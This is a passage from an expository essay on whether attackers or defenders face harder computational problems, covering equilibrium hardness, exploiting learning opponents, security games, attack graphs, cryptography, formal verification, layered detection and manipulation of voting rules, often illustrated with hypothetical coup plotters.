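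Deng and colleagues also show how bad an approximation can be and still be hard to find. In polynomial time, the best guarantee for two players is an ε of about 0.31, and for three players it is 0.5. As the number of players grows, the guarantee approaches 1, which any strategies at all would satisfy. Suppose a government wants an arrangement in which at least one officer in ten has no large reason to change course, where "large" means nine-tenths of the whole range of payoffs. This sounds like a very modest aim. But for games with enough players, Deng and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method always finds such an arrangement, if the PPAD version of the hypothesis holds. (The games need more than 50 players, because simple methods can deal with fewer.)

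These are all worst-case results, and typical games can be much easier. Bárány, Vempala and Vetta (2007) studied two-player games whose payoffs are independent random numbers. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025) summarises their work: such a game usually has an equilibrium in which each player mixes only two actions, and a simple search finds it in time slightly above *n*³ for *n* actions. The upper bound on the chance of failure shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/log *n*. Ignoring constants, the bound is 14% for a thousand actions and 7% for a million.

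Bárány and colleagues' result weakens the claim that solving the game is infeasible, but only slightly for a contest over a country, because political payoffs are far from independent. An officer who would gain from one plot would probably gain from similar ones. Such structure can make a game easier or harder to solve than a random one.

### Best responses to a fixed strategy

An attacker can use the same calculation that exposed the rock-heavy player, comparing the average payoffs of its own actions. This works whenever the opponent's strategy is fixed and known, and the game is small enough to write out as a table of payoffs. With a thousand actions on each side, the calculation takes about a million multiplications.

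The difference is even larger when there are many players. A payoff table for 50 garrison commanders with two options each has about 10^15 entries, one for every combination of choices. Rubinstein proved that in games with *n* players, anyone who learns payoffs by asking about one combination at a time needs a number of questions exponential in *n* to find even an approximate equilibrium. A single player who knows everyone else's strategy can estimate an action's average payoff by randomly sampling the others' choices. If payoffs are between 0 and 1, about 1,100 samples are enough to estimate that average to within 0.05 with 99% confidence, however many players there are.

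This is the strongest theoretical support for the claim that finding a weakness takes much less computation than solving the game. It assumes that the attacker knows its opponents' strategies, that those strategies stay fixed, and that the attacker can list its own actions. The last assumption can fail when plans are long. With thirty steps and ten choices at each, there are 10^30 possible plans, too many to compare. An attacker can often work backwards from the last step instead, but only if its opponents' behaviour depends solely on the present situation.

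### Opponents with a memory

Bai, Jin and Yu's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) studies opponents whose behaviour depends on the past. It uses a two-player zero-sum game played in steps, where the players' moves determine both the rewards and the next situation. The opponent follows a fixed rule that the attacker doesn't know and can learn about only by playing the game many times.

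If the opponent's choices depend only on the present situation, learning a best response is an ordinary problem in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), and efficient methods exist. If the opponent's choices can depend on everything that has happened so far, the problem becomes as hard as *learning parity with noise*, even in a game with two situations and two actions for each player. Cryptographers believe learning parity with noise is so hard that they have built encryption schemes on it.

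For example, a sentry might ask every visitor the same hundred yes-or-no questions. The sentry has a secret list of some of these questions and lets a visitor in if the number of yeses to the questions on the list is odd. One time in ten, at random, the sentry does the opposite. This is a large weakness, because anyone who knows the list can get in 90% of the time. If the sentry made no random errors, an observer could work out the list by algebra after watching a little over a hundred visitors who answered at random. But no known method finds the list quickly when the sentry makes these errors, and there are about 10^30 possible lists.

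Yet Bai and colleagues' own algorithms learn an approximate equilibrium of the same games in polynomial time. Solving the game is then easier than finding the best way to exploit a particular opponent. The attacker can guarantee the value of the game but can't find how to win the extra amount that the opponent's flaw would allow. A defender whom nobody can exploit in practice can therefore still have high exploitability. This protection lasts only while the defender's secret is kept, because an attacker who learns it by bribing the sentry no longer has a computational problem to solve.

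*Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) studies opponents who have memories but follow simple habits. The attacker doesn't know the rules of the game and never learns who won a round, but it sees the opponent's moves and knows what kind of habit the opponent has. The opponent knows the rules and follows the habit without randomness. The games are symmetric and zero-sum. Each round is a win, a draw or a loss, and every action beats at least one other and loses to at least one other.

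One such opponent always plays whatever would have beaten the attacker's last move. The attacker plays each of its *n* actions once and notes the reply in the following round. After *n* + 1 rounds it knows what beats each action and can predict the opponent's next move, so it wins every round from then on, which in rock-paper-scissors means from the fifth round. Another opponent believes in the gambler's fallacy and plays to beat whichever action the attacker has used least, as if that action were overdue. The attacker wins every round against it from round 3*n*. Blum and Dutz also show how to beat players who repeat a winning action and change a losing one, and players who choose whatever would have done best so far.

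Their attacker benefits greatly from knowing what type of habit the opponent has. Their general method for predicting an opponent starts with a list of every possible set of rules and every way of breaking ties, then crosses off those that predict wrongly. It makes few mistakes, but with ten actions the initial list has about 10^54 entries. Correct predictions also don't guarantee winning. In one of their examples, the attacker predicts every move correctly but never wins, because it has guessed a set of rules that fits everything it has seen but is wrong.

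### Opponents who learn

Many defenders change their behaviour as they gain experience. The usual model has a *learner*, who follows a known learning rule over *T* rounds, and an *optimiser*, who represents the attacker and plans against that rule. Under a common rule, called Hedge or multiplicative weights, the learner tracks the total each action would have earned so far and chooses each action with probability proportional to *e* to the power η times its total, where η is the learning rate. The learner's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by playing its single best action in every round, against the same moves by the opponent. Hedge is a no-regret rule, meaning that with a suitable η the regret per round shrinks towards zero as *T* grows.

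In two-player zero-sum games, the attacker's problem is easy even if the attacker can't look ahead. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, consider an attacker who plays a best response to the learner's current probabilities in every round. This attacker earns at least the value of the game each round, and the learner's small regret limits how much more any plan could earn, so the attacker's total is close to the best possible.

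An opponent can win little from such learners, however. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) gives explicit strategies that force a family of them, including Hedge, to lose as much as their guarantees allow, up to constant factors. With the usual choice of η, the loss is on the order of √*T* over *T* rounds. For 10,000 rounds, that is roughly 100 rounds' worth of payoff, or 1%.

In general-sum games an attacker can win more, but planning the best attack becomes intractable. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proves this even for an attacker that knows both players' payoffs, the number of rounds, the learner's rule (Hedge) and the value of η. The number of actions can grow with *T*, but only as a small power of it. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time attacker can always come within *cT* of the best possible total, where *c*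 is some fixed positive number. The attacker's average shortfall per round therefore doesn't always shrink to zero as the game gets longer.

The proof turns the attack into a travelling salesman problem in which every distance is 1 or 2. The order of the attacker's moves matters, like the order of the cities, because each move changes how the learner will respond to later ones.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis showed in October 2026 that the difficulty extends beyond Hedge to any deterministic rule that rarely chooses an action whose running total has fallen well behind another's. Letting the attacker randomize its actions in every round doesn't help, even if its target is only the best sequence without randomization.

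Equilibria can also be easy to find in a game where exploitation is hard. Overman (2026), in *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games*, studied games in which the two players' payoffs add up to a number that depends on the attacker's action multiplied by a number that depends on the learner's, rather than to zero as in a zero-sum game. Known methods find an equilibrium of any such game in polynomial time. In Overman's model, the learner follows a continuous-time version of Hedge, starts with no preference among its actions and can have any number of them, and the attacker knows everything. Calculating the attacker's best total payoff to within 0.1 is then NP-hard, even if the attacker must use one fixed mixture of actions throughout.

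This result shows that solving a game is not always harder than exploiting an opponent. However, all three hardness proofs concern optimal or near-optimal exploitation, while the attacker in the satisficing argument only needs to exploit the opponent well enough to succeed.

### Optimal and adequate exploitation

Overman's paper includes a game small enough to work through by hand. The game is like a contractor sending shipments to a ministry, which either inspects each one or lets it through. If a shipment is legitimate, the ministry gains 1 by letting it through, because that saves time, and the contractor gains nothing. If a shipment is contraband, the contractor gains 1 if the ministry lets it through and 0 otherwise. The ministry gets 0 either way because it never notices the harm.

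The ministry begins by inspecting half the time. The contractor's best plan is to train the ministry with honest shipments for a time *t* and then to switch to contraband for good. After the training, the ministry waves shipments through with probability σ(η*t*), where σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)) is a curve that rises from one half towards 1. The contractor's total is therefore

(*T* − *t*) × σ(η*t*).

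More training makes the ministry more trusting but leaves less time to profit from its trust. If η*T* = 20, the totals are as follows:

| Share of the time spent on training | Chance that contraband then gets through | Contractor's total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.50*T* |
| 5% | 73% | 0.69*T* |
| 10% | 88% | 0.79*T* |
| 13.9% (the best choice) | 94% | 0.81*T* |
| 20% | 98% | 0.79*T* |
| 30% | 99.8% | 0.70*T* |
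| 50% | almost 100% | 0.50*T* |

Finding the exact optimum requires Lambert's *W* function, but a contractor who trains for a tenth of the time earns about 98% as much. Training for any share of the time from 9% to 22% earns at least 95% of the optimum. The contractor doesn't need to know η, the rate at which the ministry learns, because training for a tenth of the time earns at least 90% of the optimum whatever its value. Doing the training first does matter, because mixing honest and contraband shipments in constant proportions earns at most about 0.67*T*.

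One small game can't show that the gap between optimal and adequate plans is small in general. This one also favors the attacker, because contraband never causes the ministry a loss that would lead it to change its habits. A ministry that discovered even some of the contraband would start inspecting again, and the contractor would have to pay for more training.

An imperfect plan can also do well in the hard games in Overman's proof, where the hard part is getting the last few per cent of the payoff. These games are built from the problem of finding the largest group of officers who all trust one another. The attacker divides its effort among officers, and dividing it equally among *k* officers who all trust one another earns almost exactly 1 − 1/*k* of a fixed ceiling. If the largest such group has 20 members, the best plan earns 95% of the ceiling. A group of ten earns 90%, and any two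 officers who trust each other earn 50%. It is NP-hard to come within 0.1 of the best payoff, but with 100 officers the ceiling is about 3,333 on the same scale.

The proof by Assos and colleagues starts from a similarly narrow gap. For their version of the travelling salesman problem, the known hardness result rules out guaranteeing a tour within about 0.19% of the shortest. That makes *c* small, and the theorem doesn't rule out an attacker reaching, say, 90% of the best total.

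Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis start from a problem with a much wider gap between its two cases. Their attacker must "activate" certain options before profiting from them, but activating two incompatible ones sets off responses that limit the reward. A plotter faces a similar problem when recruiting officers from many regiments, if some are rivals who would betray the plot on finding each other in it. The underlying problem is to distinguish cases where the plotters can recruit a compatible officer from every regiment from cases where they can do so in no more than one regiment in 128. This is NP-hard, so even where a complete set of recruits exists, no fast method can be sure of finding more than a small fraction of it. The resulting loss per round is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. But the theorem does show that an attacker who needs many compatible pieces can find even an adequate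 plan hard to find, so settling for less doesn't always make planning easier, as it does in the contractor's problem.

These results also concern the worst case. Assos and colleagues list several settings where efficient attacks on learners exist, including games with two actions per player, learners with small memories, and some auctions and contracts. In repeated auctions, a seller facing a bidder who uses Hedge can extract nearly everything the goods are worth to the bidder.

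### Protection for learners

A defender who expects manipulation can use a learning rule with low *swap regret*, and efficient rules of this kind exist. Ordinary regret compares the learner's total payoff with what one fixed action would have earned over all rounds. Swap regret looks at each action separately and compares the learner's payoff in the rounds where it used that action with what another action would have earned in those same rounds. If an attacker builds up a habit in the learner and then exploits it, this comparison tends to reveal any loss the habit causes. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that, against a learner with low swap regret, an attacker can earn essentially no more per round than it could by announcing one fixed strategy and letting the learner respond.

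A learner can also plan for an opponent whose payoffs it doesn't know. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) considers a learner that knows its own payoffs and has a list of the opponent's possible payoffs, with a probability for each. The opponent sees the learner's rule and responds to it as well as possible. The paper shows how to construct the learner's best no-regret rule in polynomial time. If the learner isn't limited to no-regret rules, a key step in this method becomes NP-hard.

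The defender's planning problem can therefore be tractable even where the attacker's is not, which is the reverse of the usual view. But the model assumes that the learner can use any action in any round. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* reports that when each action draws on a limited budget, no learner can guarantee low regret against every sequence of moves, let alone low swap regret. For example, a police force will have no officers left for a real alarm if it answers every false one, but it may miss the real alarm if it holds officers back.

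## Theorems and models on attack and defence

A police force choosing which alarms to answer must plan against every burglar, while each burglar needs only one unguarded house. Software makers such as Mozilla put this as a maxim, that an attacker needs to find only one hole. Complexity theory gives the maxim an exact form and largely confirms it for a defender who wants the perfect defence that uses the fewest resources. The maxim is much less true of defenders who can use more resources than the minimum, react once an attack has begun, or put several obstacles in a row.

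### Some and every

An attacker needs to know whether some attack works. If one does, the attacker can prove it by listing the steps, and if a computer can check that list quickly, the question is in NP. The defender's question, whether every attack fails, is then in coNP, the class of questions for which a computer can quickly check evidence that the answer is "no". Here that evidence is a working attack, but there may be no comparably short proof that a defence stops every attack. Most researchers think that NP and coNP differ, though this is unproved.

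The defender also has to choose the defence, so the question becomes whether there is *some* set of measures against which *every* attack fails. Questions of this form make up the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, whose first level is NP. If the defender can also react to the attack, the question becomes whether there are *some* measures such that, for *every* attack, *some* reaction limits the damage. Questions of this form make up the third level, and each further switch between "some" and "every" adds a level.

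Suppose again that a plotter needs ten officers who all trust one another, and that the government can send any five of its hundred officers abroad. The government can choose the five in about 75 million ways, and each choice leaves about 10 trillion groups of ten to check. Even with a machine that could instantly find a group of ten who all trust one another, the government would have to try one choice after another. With 200 officers and 20 postings abroad, there would be about 10^27 choices. Rutenburg proved in 1993 that this kind of problem is *complete* for the second level, meaning that it belongs to that level and is as hard as anything else in it.

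*Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems* (Grüne, Johannes and colleagues, 2026) shows that the officers are a typical case. It takes 26 classic NP-complete problems, including the travelling salesman problem, and adds a contest to each. Two players take turns, one protecting pieces of the problem and the other blocking pieces, and then the first player has to build a solution from what is left. With *k* turns, the resulting problem is complete for the *k*-th level of the polynomial hierarchy. With no fixed limit on turns, it is complete for *PSPACE*, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time.

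Planning an attack can be hard even when the underlying problem is easy. A computer can quickly find the shortest route between two towns, and it can quickly find the single road whose closure would lengthen the journey most, but choosing which few roads to block to lengthen it most is NP-hard.

The higher levels also put problems beyond some standard tools. Planners in industry often write a problem as an integer program, which is a linear program restricted to whole numbers, and leave the rest to commercial software. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* (2023) adds more than 70 problems to the second and third levels and points out that none of them has an integer program of polynomial size. (This assumes that the levels really are distinct. If P equals NP, the whole ladder collapses into P, and defenders' problems become easy along with attackers'.)

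These are also worst-case results, so particular cases can be easy. If an army's circles of trust all depend on three popular colonels, the government needs no theory to see whom it should post abroad.

### A game in three moves

So far the defender has had the harder problem, but the ladder counts moves and doesn't care who makes them. Nabli, Carvalho and Hosteins (2020), in *Complexity of the Multilevel Critical Node Problem*, worked this out for a game that could describe an epidemic or a conspiracy. In the conspiracy version, a government first makes a few officers immune to recruitment, perhaps by promoting them. The plotter sees which ones and recruits a few others. The government then isolates a few more, and the plot spreads along friendships to everyone it can still reach. Nabli and colleagues classified the whole game and the smaller games inside it:

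| Who is planning | Officers all count alike | Officers differ in cost or value |
|---|---|---|
| Plotter, if the government can't react | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Government, reacting to a known attack | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Plotter, if the government will react | NP-hard | Second level |
| Government, immunising officers with no chance to react later | NP-complete | Second level |
| Government, immunising officers and able to react later | Third level | Third level |

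The entry for the whole game with officers who all count equally comes from *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2024). Nabli and colleagues had previously shown only that that game was NP-hard.

The easiest problem in the table is the plotter's when the defence is fixed. Once the government has made its choices, the remaining officers fall into separate groups of friends, and the plotter only has to count the groups and recruit one officer in each of the largest. But if the government can react, the plotter has to find an attack that does well against every reaction. When officers differ in value, this problem is on the second level, as is the government's problem when it has to immunise officers without a second chance.

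Planning therefore falls to whoever has to move before others respond. A company that ships a program to a million machines moves first, and the attacker can then study the program for as long as necessary. On the night of a coup, the plotters move first and the loyal commanders respond.

A game can also be easy overall even if it has a hard problem in the middle. Nabli and colleagues give the example of a defender with enough vaccine for everybody, who can ignore the difficulty of the attacker's problem. So defenders with money to spare can satisfice, just as attackers can.

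### Attack graphs

Security engineers draw a network's weaknesses as an *attack graph*. Each point is a position an intruder might hold, such as an ordinary user's account or control of the mail server, and each arrow is a way to get from one position to another. Finding a path from the internet to the most valuable machine is as easy as finding a chain of trust between two officers, and takes about as many steps as there are arrows.

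In a plain network, where each fix removes one arrow, the defender's problem is easy too. The smallest set of arrows whose removal blocks every path is a *minimum cut*, and its size equals the greatest number of paths that share no arrow. Standard methods find both at once in polynomial time. If the greatest number is three, the defender needs exactly three fixes. Having to block every path adds almost no difficulty here, because the three paths are a short proof that fewer fixes would not be enough.

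A real fix rarely removes just one arrow. One update may remove hundreds, because the same faulty program runs on hundreds of machines. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) reports a 2002 proof by Sheyner and colleagues that choosing the fewest weaknesses to remove is NP-complete when removing one weakness can remove many arrows. Their graphs have a point for every possible state of the whole network, so the same weakness appears in many places.

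NP-hardness can force the defender to make more fixes than necessary here, but it does not make defence impossible. Suppose every known attack combines two flaws, and fixing either one stops it. The defender can pick any attack that still works, fix both its flaws, and repeat until no attack is left. The attacks picked share no flaws, and any successful defence has to fix at least one flaw in each, so this method makes at most twice as many fixes as necessary. Subhash Khot and Oded Regev showed that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, and OpenAI's model has since proved the conjecture. Many organisations could manage twice the minimum number of fixes, but they can't fix flaws that nobody on their side knows about.

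Blocking only an attacker's short paths through a network can be harder to plan than blocking every path, though it may require blocking fewer connections. Intruders often move from one account to the next through *Active Directory*, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions in an organisation's network. A defender might block only the short paths, expecting to catch anyone who takes a long one. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) draws on a proof that this is NP-hard even if the aim is just to make every path at least five steps long.

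In *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, Tan, Chin and Ling (2026) study intruders who can fail, try again, get locked out and switch to another route. The attacker's score falls exponentially with the time taken. If detection is equally likely at every moment, one can read the score as the chance of arriving before anyone notices.

In one example, an attacker must choose between two routes before being detected, which takes 1 unit of time on average. The first route is certain to work but takes 2.5 units, so it succeeds 8% of the time (e^(−2.5)). The second starts with a barrier that takes 1 unit and can always be broken. Behind it are 20 doors, each of which can be tried once, takes 0.1 units to try and has a one in ten chance of opening. This route succeeds 18% of the time. An attacker who treats it as 20 separate routes, each with its own barrier,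 will wrongly prefer the first.

The number of possible plans grows exponentially, because a plan must cover every sequence of successes and failures. But Tan and colleagues found a fast way to compute the best plan for graphs that consist of parts placed side by side or one after another. The attacker scores each available obstacle and always tries the one with the highest score. This supports the claim that exploiting a fixed defence is easy.

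The defender, like the attacker, can plan efficiently in this model, although it still has to allow for every possible attack. It has a fixed amount of delay to spread over the obstacles, and the attacker's best score is a convex function of how the defender spreads it. A method that keeps lowering that score therefore can't get stuck at a poor solution.

### Guards and targets

In a *security game*, a defender assigns guards to targets, and an attacker who has watched for a while chooses where to strike. Suppose there is one guard, and an attacker gains 3 from taking an unguarded palace, 1 from an unguarded radio station, and nothing from attacking a guarded building. If the guard always stands at the palace, the attacker takes the station and gains 1. If the guard chooses at random each day, with a 75% chance of the palace and a 25% chance of the station, an attacker who knows these odds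 but not that day's choice gains 0.75 on average from attacking either target.

Announcing those odds does no harm, and in general-sum games an announcement can help. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, give a small example that one can read as a ministry inspecting a contractor. The first number is the ministry's payoff and the second the contractor's:

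| | Contractor cheats | Contractor complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Ministry does not inspect** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Ministry inspects** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Inspecting lowers the ministry's payoff by 1 whatever the contractor does, so in the only equilibrium the ministry never inspects, the contractor cheats, and the ministry's payoff is 2. If the ministry can commit to inspecting 51% of the time, the contractor does better by complying, and the ministry's expected payoff rises to 3.49.

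Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that the best commitment takes polynomial time to compute in any two-player game small enough to write out as a table, although finding an equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-complete. For each of the attacker's options, their method uses linear programming to find the defender's best strategy among those that make the attacker prefer that option. It then keeps the best of these strategies.

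There are about 17 trillion ways to place ten guards among a hundred targets, which makes the table too large to write out. Korzhyk and colleagues avoid listing them by working with the probability that each target is guarded. If each guard covers one target, a classical theorem converts those probabilities into a random timetable, so planning takes polynomial time even if some guards can cover only certain targets.

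The shortcut can fail when one guard covers several targets. An air marshal, for example, flies out on one flight and back on another. Suppose there are two outbound flights, A and B, and two return flights, C and D. One marshal can fly A then C, or B then D. The other can fly A then D, or B then C. If each marshal tosses a coin, every flight has a half chance of carrying the first marshal and a half chance of carrying the second. This appears to add up to certain protection, but any pair of trips shares a flight, so the marshals always cover three flights and miss one. Korzhyk and colleagues prove where the boundary lies:

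| Targets per guard | Identical guards | Guards with different abilities |
|---|---|---|
| One | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Two | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Three or more | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Not knowing the attacker also makes planning harder. *Open problem* (Conitzer, 2026) considers a defender who faces one of several types of attacker, each with its own preferences among targets. Computing the defender's best commitment is then NP-hard, even when each guard can protect only one target. Conitzer and colleagues' method for finding an equilibrium seems fast, but nobody has proved that it always is.

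Los Angeles International Airport has used one of these methods to place checkpoints and dog teams at random, and researchers built another to assign US air marshals to flights. Their success shows that a defender who commits publicly to a strategy isn't necessarily helpless. But even a perfect plan can't make up for a shortage of guards. If ten guards protect a hundred equally valuable buildings as well as possible, an attacker still finds any given building unguarded nine days in ten.

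### Hardness on the defender's side and the attacker's

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and genuine mail. Many classifiers will put an input in the wrong category after a tiny, carefully chosen change to it. Inputs changed in this way are called *adversarial examples*. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) asked whether this weakness persists because defenders have too little data or too little computing power.

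Lack of data is probably not what makes robust classifiers hard to learn. For a broad set of tasks, Bubeck and colleagues prove that if a robust classifier exists, a fairly small number of examples is enough to find it, given unlimited time. They then construct a task where a robust classifier exists and an ordinary, fragile one is easy to learn, but no efficient method that learns only from averages over the data, rather than from individual examples, can learn a robust one. Most standard methods can work this way. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) goes further, with tasks where robust classifiers exist but all of them take too long to run. In both cases computational difficulty hurts the defender, who can't find or can't use a defence that exists.

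Computational hardness can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes classifiers for which harmful changes to the input exist, but an attacker can't find them in polynomial time without breaking standard cryptography. The paper builds in this protection by modifying the learning task, and it leaves open whether the same is possible for natural tasks such as recognising images. Earlier work had shown that, for one class of simple mathematical tasks, an attacker can always find a harmful change quickly.

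Cryptographers deliberately make attack much harder than defence. A computer can choose a random 128-bit key almost instantly, but guessing it could take 2^128 attempts, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. Few other defenders can add so much to an attacker's work with so little of their own. The protection depends on average-case hardness, so it would fail if someone found a method much faster than guessing that works for typical keys. No one has proved that such a method is impossible.

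AI systems tested that belief repeatedly in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use.

In November, Anthropic released results on *lattice* cryptography, the leading replacement for systems that quantum computers could break. An attacker typically has to recover a secret from many equations that are each slightly wrong. The new attack applies to *module lattices*, which have extra algebraic structure that makes them more efficient. It runs in quasi-polynomial time on a quantum computer, where researchers had expected something much closer to exponential.

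Two American standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use module lattices. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers examined the danger a new attack poses to them. For a fixed number of components, the attack's running time is *n* raised to a power proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the size of each component. Both standards set *n* at 256. If the power were log₂ *n*, or 8, the attack would take 256^8 = 2^64 steps, which is within reach of a large organisation. The actual power is far larger, and the panel estimates that attacking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The new attack is therefore vastly slower than the old ones, which were already impractical.

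The panel expects the attack to improve, but doesn't know whether it will ever threaten the standards themselves. Anthropic also found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthen the case for them. In December NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster. Older systems may be at greater risk. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that, according to US agencies, AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat".

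This is the best evidence against the thesis that computational hardness gives defenders little protection. A capable AI system attacked one of the most important hard problems in use and made a major theoretical advance, but did not come close to breaking the standards. Hardness protects only what cryptography can secure, and an attacker can bypass it by stealing a key. It also requires designers to leave a large security margin. The panel recommends choosing the highest security level each application can support and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both.

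### Proving that software has no flaws

A defender can test a program on a billion inputs and still miss the one that breaks it. Formal verification replaces this search with a proof that covers every input, and a computer checks each step. If a reasonably short proof exists, the defender's problem then has the same form as the attacker's, because the defender needs to find one proof that every attack fails and the attacker needs to find one attack that works. A safe program may not have a short proof, but programmers can write software with the proof in mind, much as cryptographers choose the hard problems their systems rely on.

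Barak and Edelman recommended this remedy in 2022, when experts needed years to verify even a modest program. Verification now takes much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs share. The project also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

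The proofs cover 239 entry points where engineers normally use *fuzz testing*, feeding a program vast numbers of partly random inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that the program finishes normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Testing could not have shown this, because there are about 2^(500 million) such inputs.

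These guarantees apply only to a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a processor design much less common in servers than x86. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering everything a Linux process does while running one x86 program. Zellic and V12 worked with the finished machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler, the tool that translates programmers' code into processor instructions.

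A more serious limit is that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, the statement of what it should do. A payroll program could be proven never to crash and still pay anyone who asks. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with flaws of this kind, where software breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave. Such flaws rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect. A proof could rule them out only if someone had first thought of the rule and written it down.

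Verification therefore weakens the third claim, that defenders can't remove weaknesses as easily as attackers find them. It weakens the claim most for the memory errors that intruders have exploited for decades. One proof removes a whole class of flaws from a piece of code, including those nobody has found. Verification offers little help with institutions, because nobody can write down in advance everything that a loyal general staff should refuse to do.

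### Layers and detection

An attacker who can choose among several ways in needs only one of them to be weak. If the obstacles are in a row, the attacker has to get past all of them, so the defender needs only one to hold. How much this helps the defender depends on what happens when an attempt fails.

Suppose an attack has five steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds half the time. An attacker with one attempt per step has a (1/2)^5, or about 3%, chance of completing all five. With four attempts per step and no penalty for failing, the chance of completing each step rises to 15/16, and the chance of completing all five rises to about 72%.

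Now let the attacker try as often as necessary, but give each failure a chance *d* of ending the whole campaign, because someone notices and responds. The chance *s* of eventually passing a step has two parts. Half the time, the first attempt works. The other half of the time it fails, and with probability 1 − *d* the attacker survives to face the same step again:

*s* = 1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − *d*) × *s*, which gives *s* = 1/(1 + *d*).

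| Attempts at each step | Chance of passing one step | Chance of passing all five |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 3% |
| Four, with no penalty | 94% | 72% |
| Unlimited, with a 20% chance that a failure ends the campaign | 83% | 40% |
| Unlimited, with an 80% chance that a failure ends the campaign | 56% | 5% |
| Unlimited, with no penalty | 100% | 100% |

Without detection, extra layers only delay a patient attacker, who always gets through eventually. If each attempt at a layer has a 50% chance of success, five layers take ten attempts on average and a hundred take two hundred. With detection, each layer also reduces the attacker's chance of getting through by the same proportion. If each failed attempt has a 20% chance of ending the campaign, the defender needs 26 layers to bring the attacker's chance below 1%. At 80%, eight are enough. With five layers and 20% detection, the attacker's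 chance is 40%. Doubling the layers would cut it to 16%, while raising detection to 80% would cut it to 5%.

Detection also has to lead to a response. *d* stays at zero if nobody answers the alarm, or if a government discovers a plot but can't arrest the plotters. An attacker can test a program against a copy of the target on their own machine and fail ten thousand times without raising an alarm. Failed approaches to army officers are much harder to hide.

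All these figures depend on attempts being independent, both across steps and across repeated attempts at the same step. If one password opens all five doors, the attacker's chance with a single attempt is 50% instead of 3%. If there is only a 10% chance that one flaw opens everything, and the attacker still passes each layer half the time overall, the chance of passing all five with one attempt at each is 12%, nearly four times the original figure. Assuming that repeated attempts at the same step are independent, by contrast, favours the attacker. If half of all doors are impossible to open, trying the same door again achieves nothing, and the chance stays at 3% even with unlimited attempts.

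The calculation also covers only one campaign. A defender who stops each campaign 95% of the time has about an even chance of losing at least once to thirteen independent ones. With many attackers, the defender must again stop every campaign, while the attackers need only one to succeed. How quickly the risk of a loss grows depends on whether failed attackers can try again. A criminal group that loses access to one company can try another the next day, while officers who fail in a coup seldom get to lead a second.

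## Voting, where hardness was proposed as a protection

Cryptographers deliberately make attackers solve hard problems. In 1989 three researchers proposed that election designers could do the same, which started the most direct test so far of whether computational hardness can protect an institution. Elections suit this test because a theorem guarantees that they have weaknesses, so the only question is whether anyone can find them.

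### A weakness in every voting rule

A voting rule takes each voter's ranking of the candidates and picks a winner. A voter *manipulates* an election by submitting a false ranking and getting a better winner as a result. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that every rule under which three or more candidates can win is open to this in some situation. The only exception is a dictatorship, where one voter's ranking decides everything. (The theorem is about rules that leave nothing to chance.)

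The Borda count is a good example. With four candidates, each ballot gives 3 points to the candidate in first place, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and 0 to the last. Suppose five officers are choosing a chief of staff from A, B, C and D:

| Ballots | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two officers: B, A, C, D | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| One officer: A, B, D, C | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| One officer: C, D, B, A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
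| Total from these four | 7 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Final total if the fifth officer votes A, B, C, D | 10 | **11** | 6 | 3 |
| Final total if the fifth officer votes A, C, D, B | **10** | 9 | 7 | 4 |

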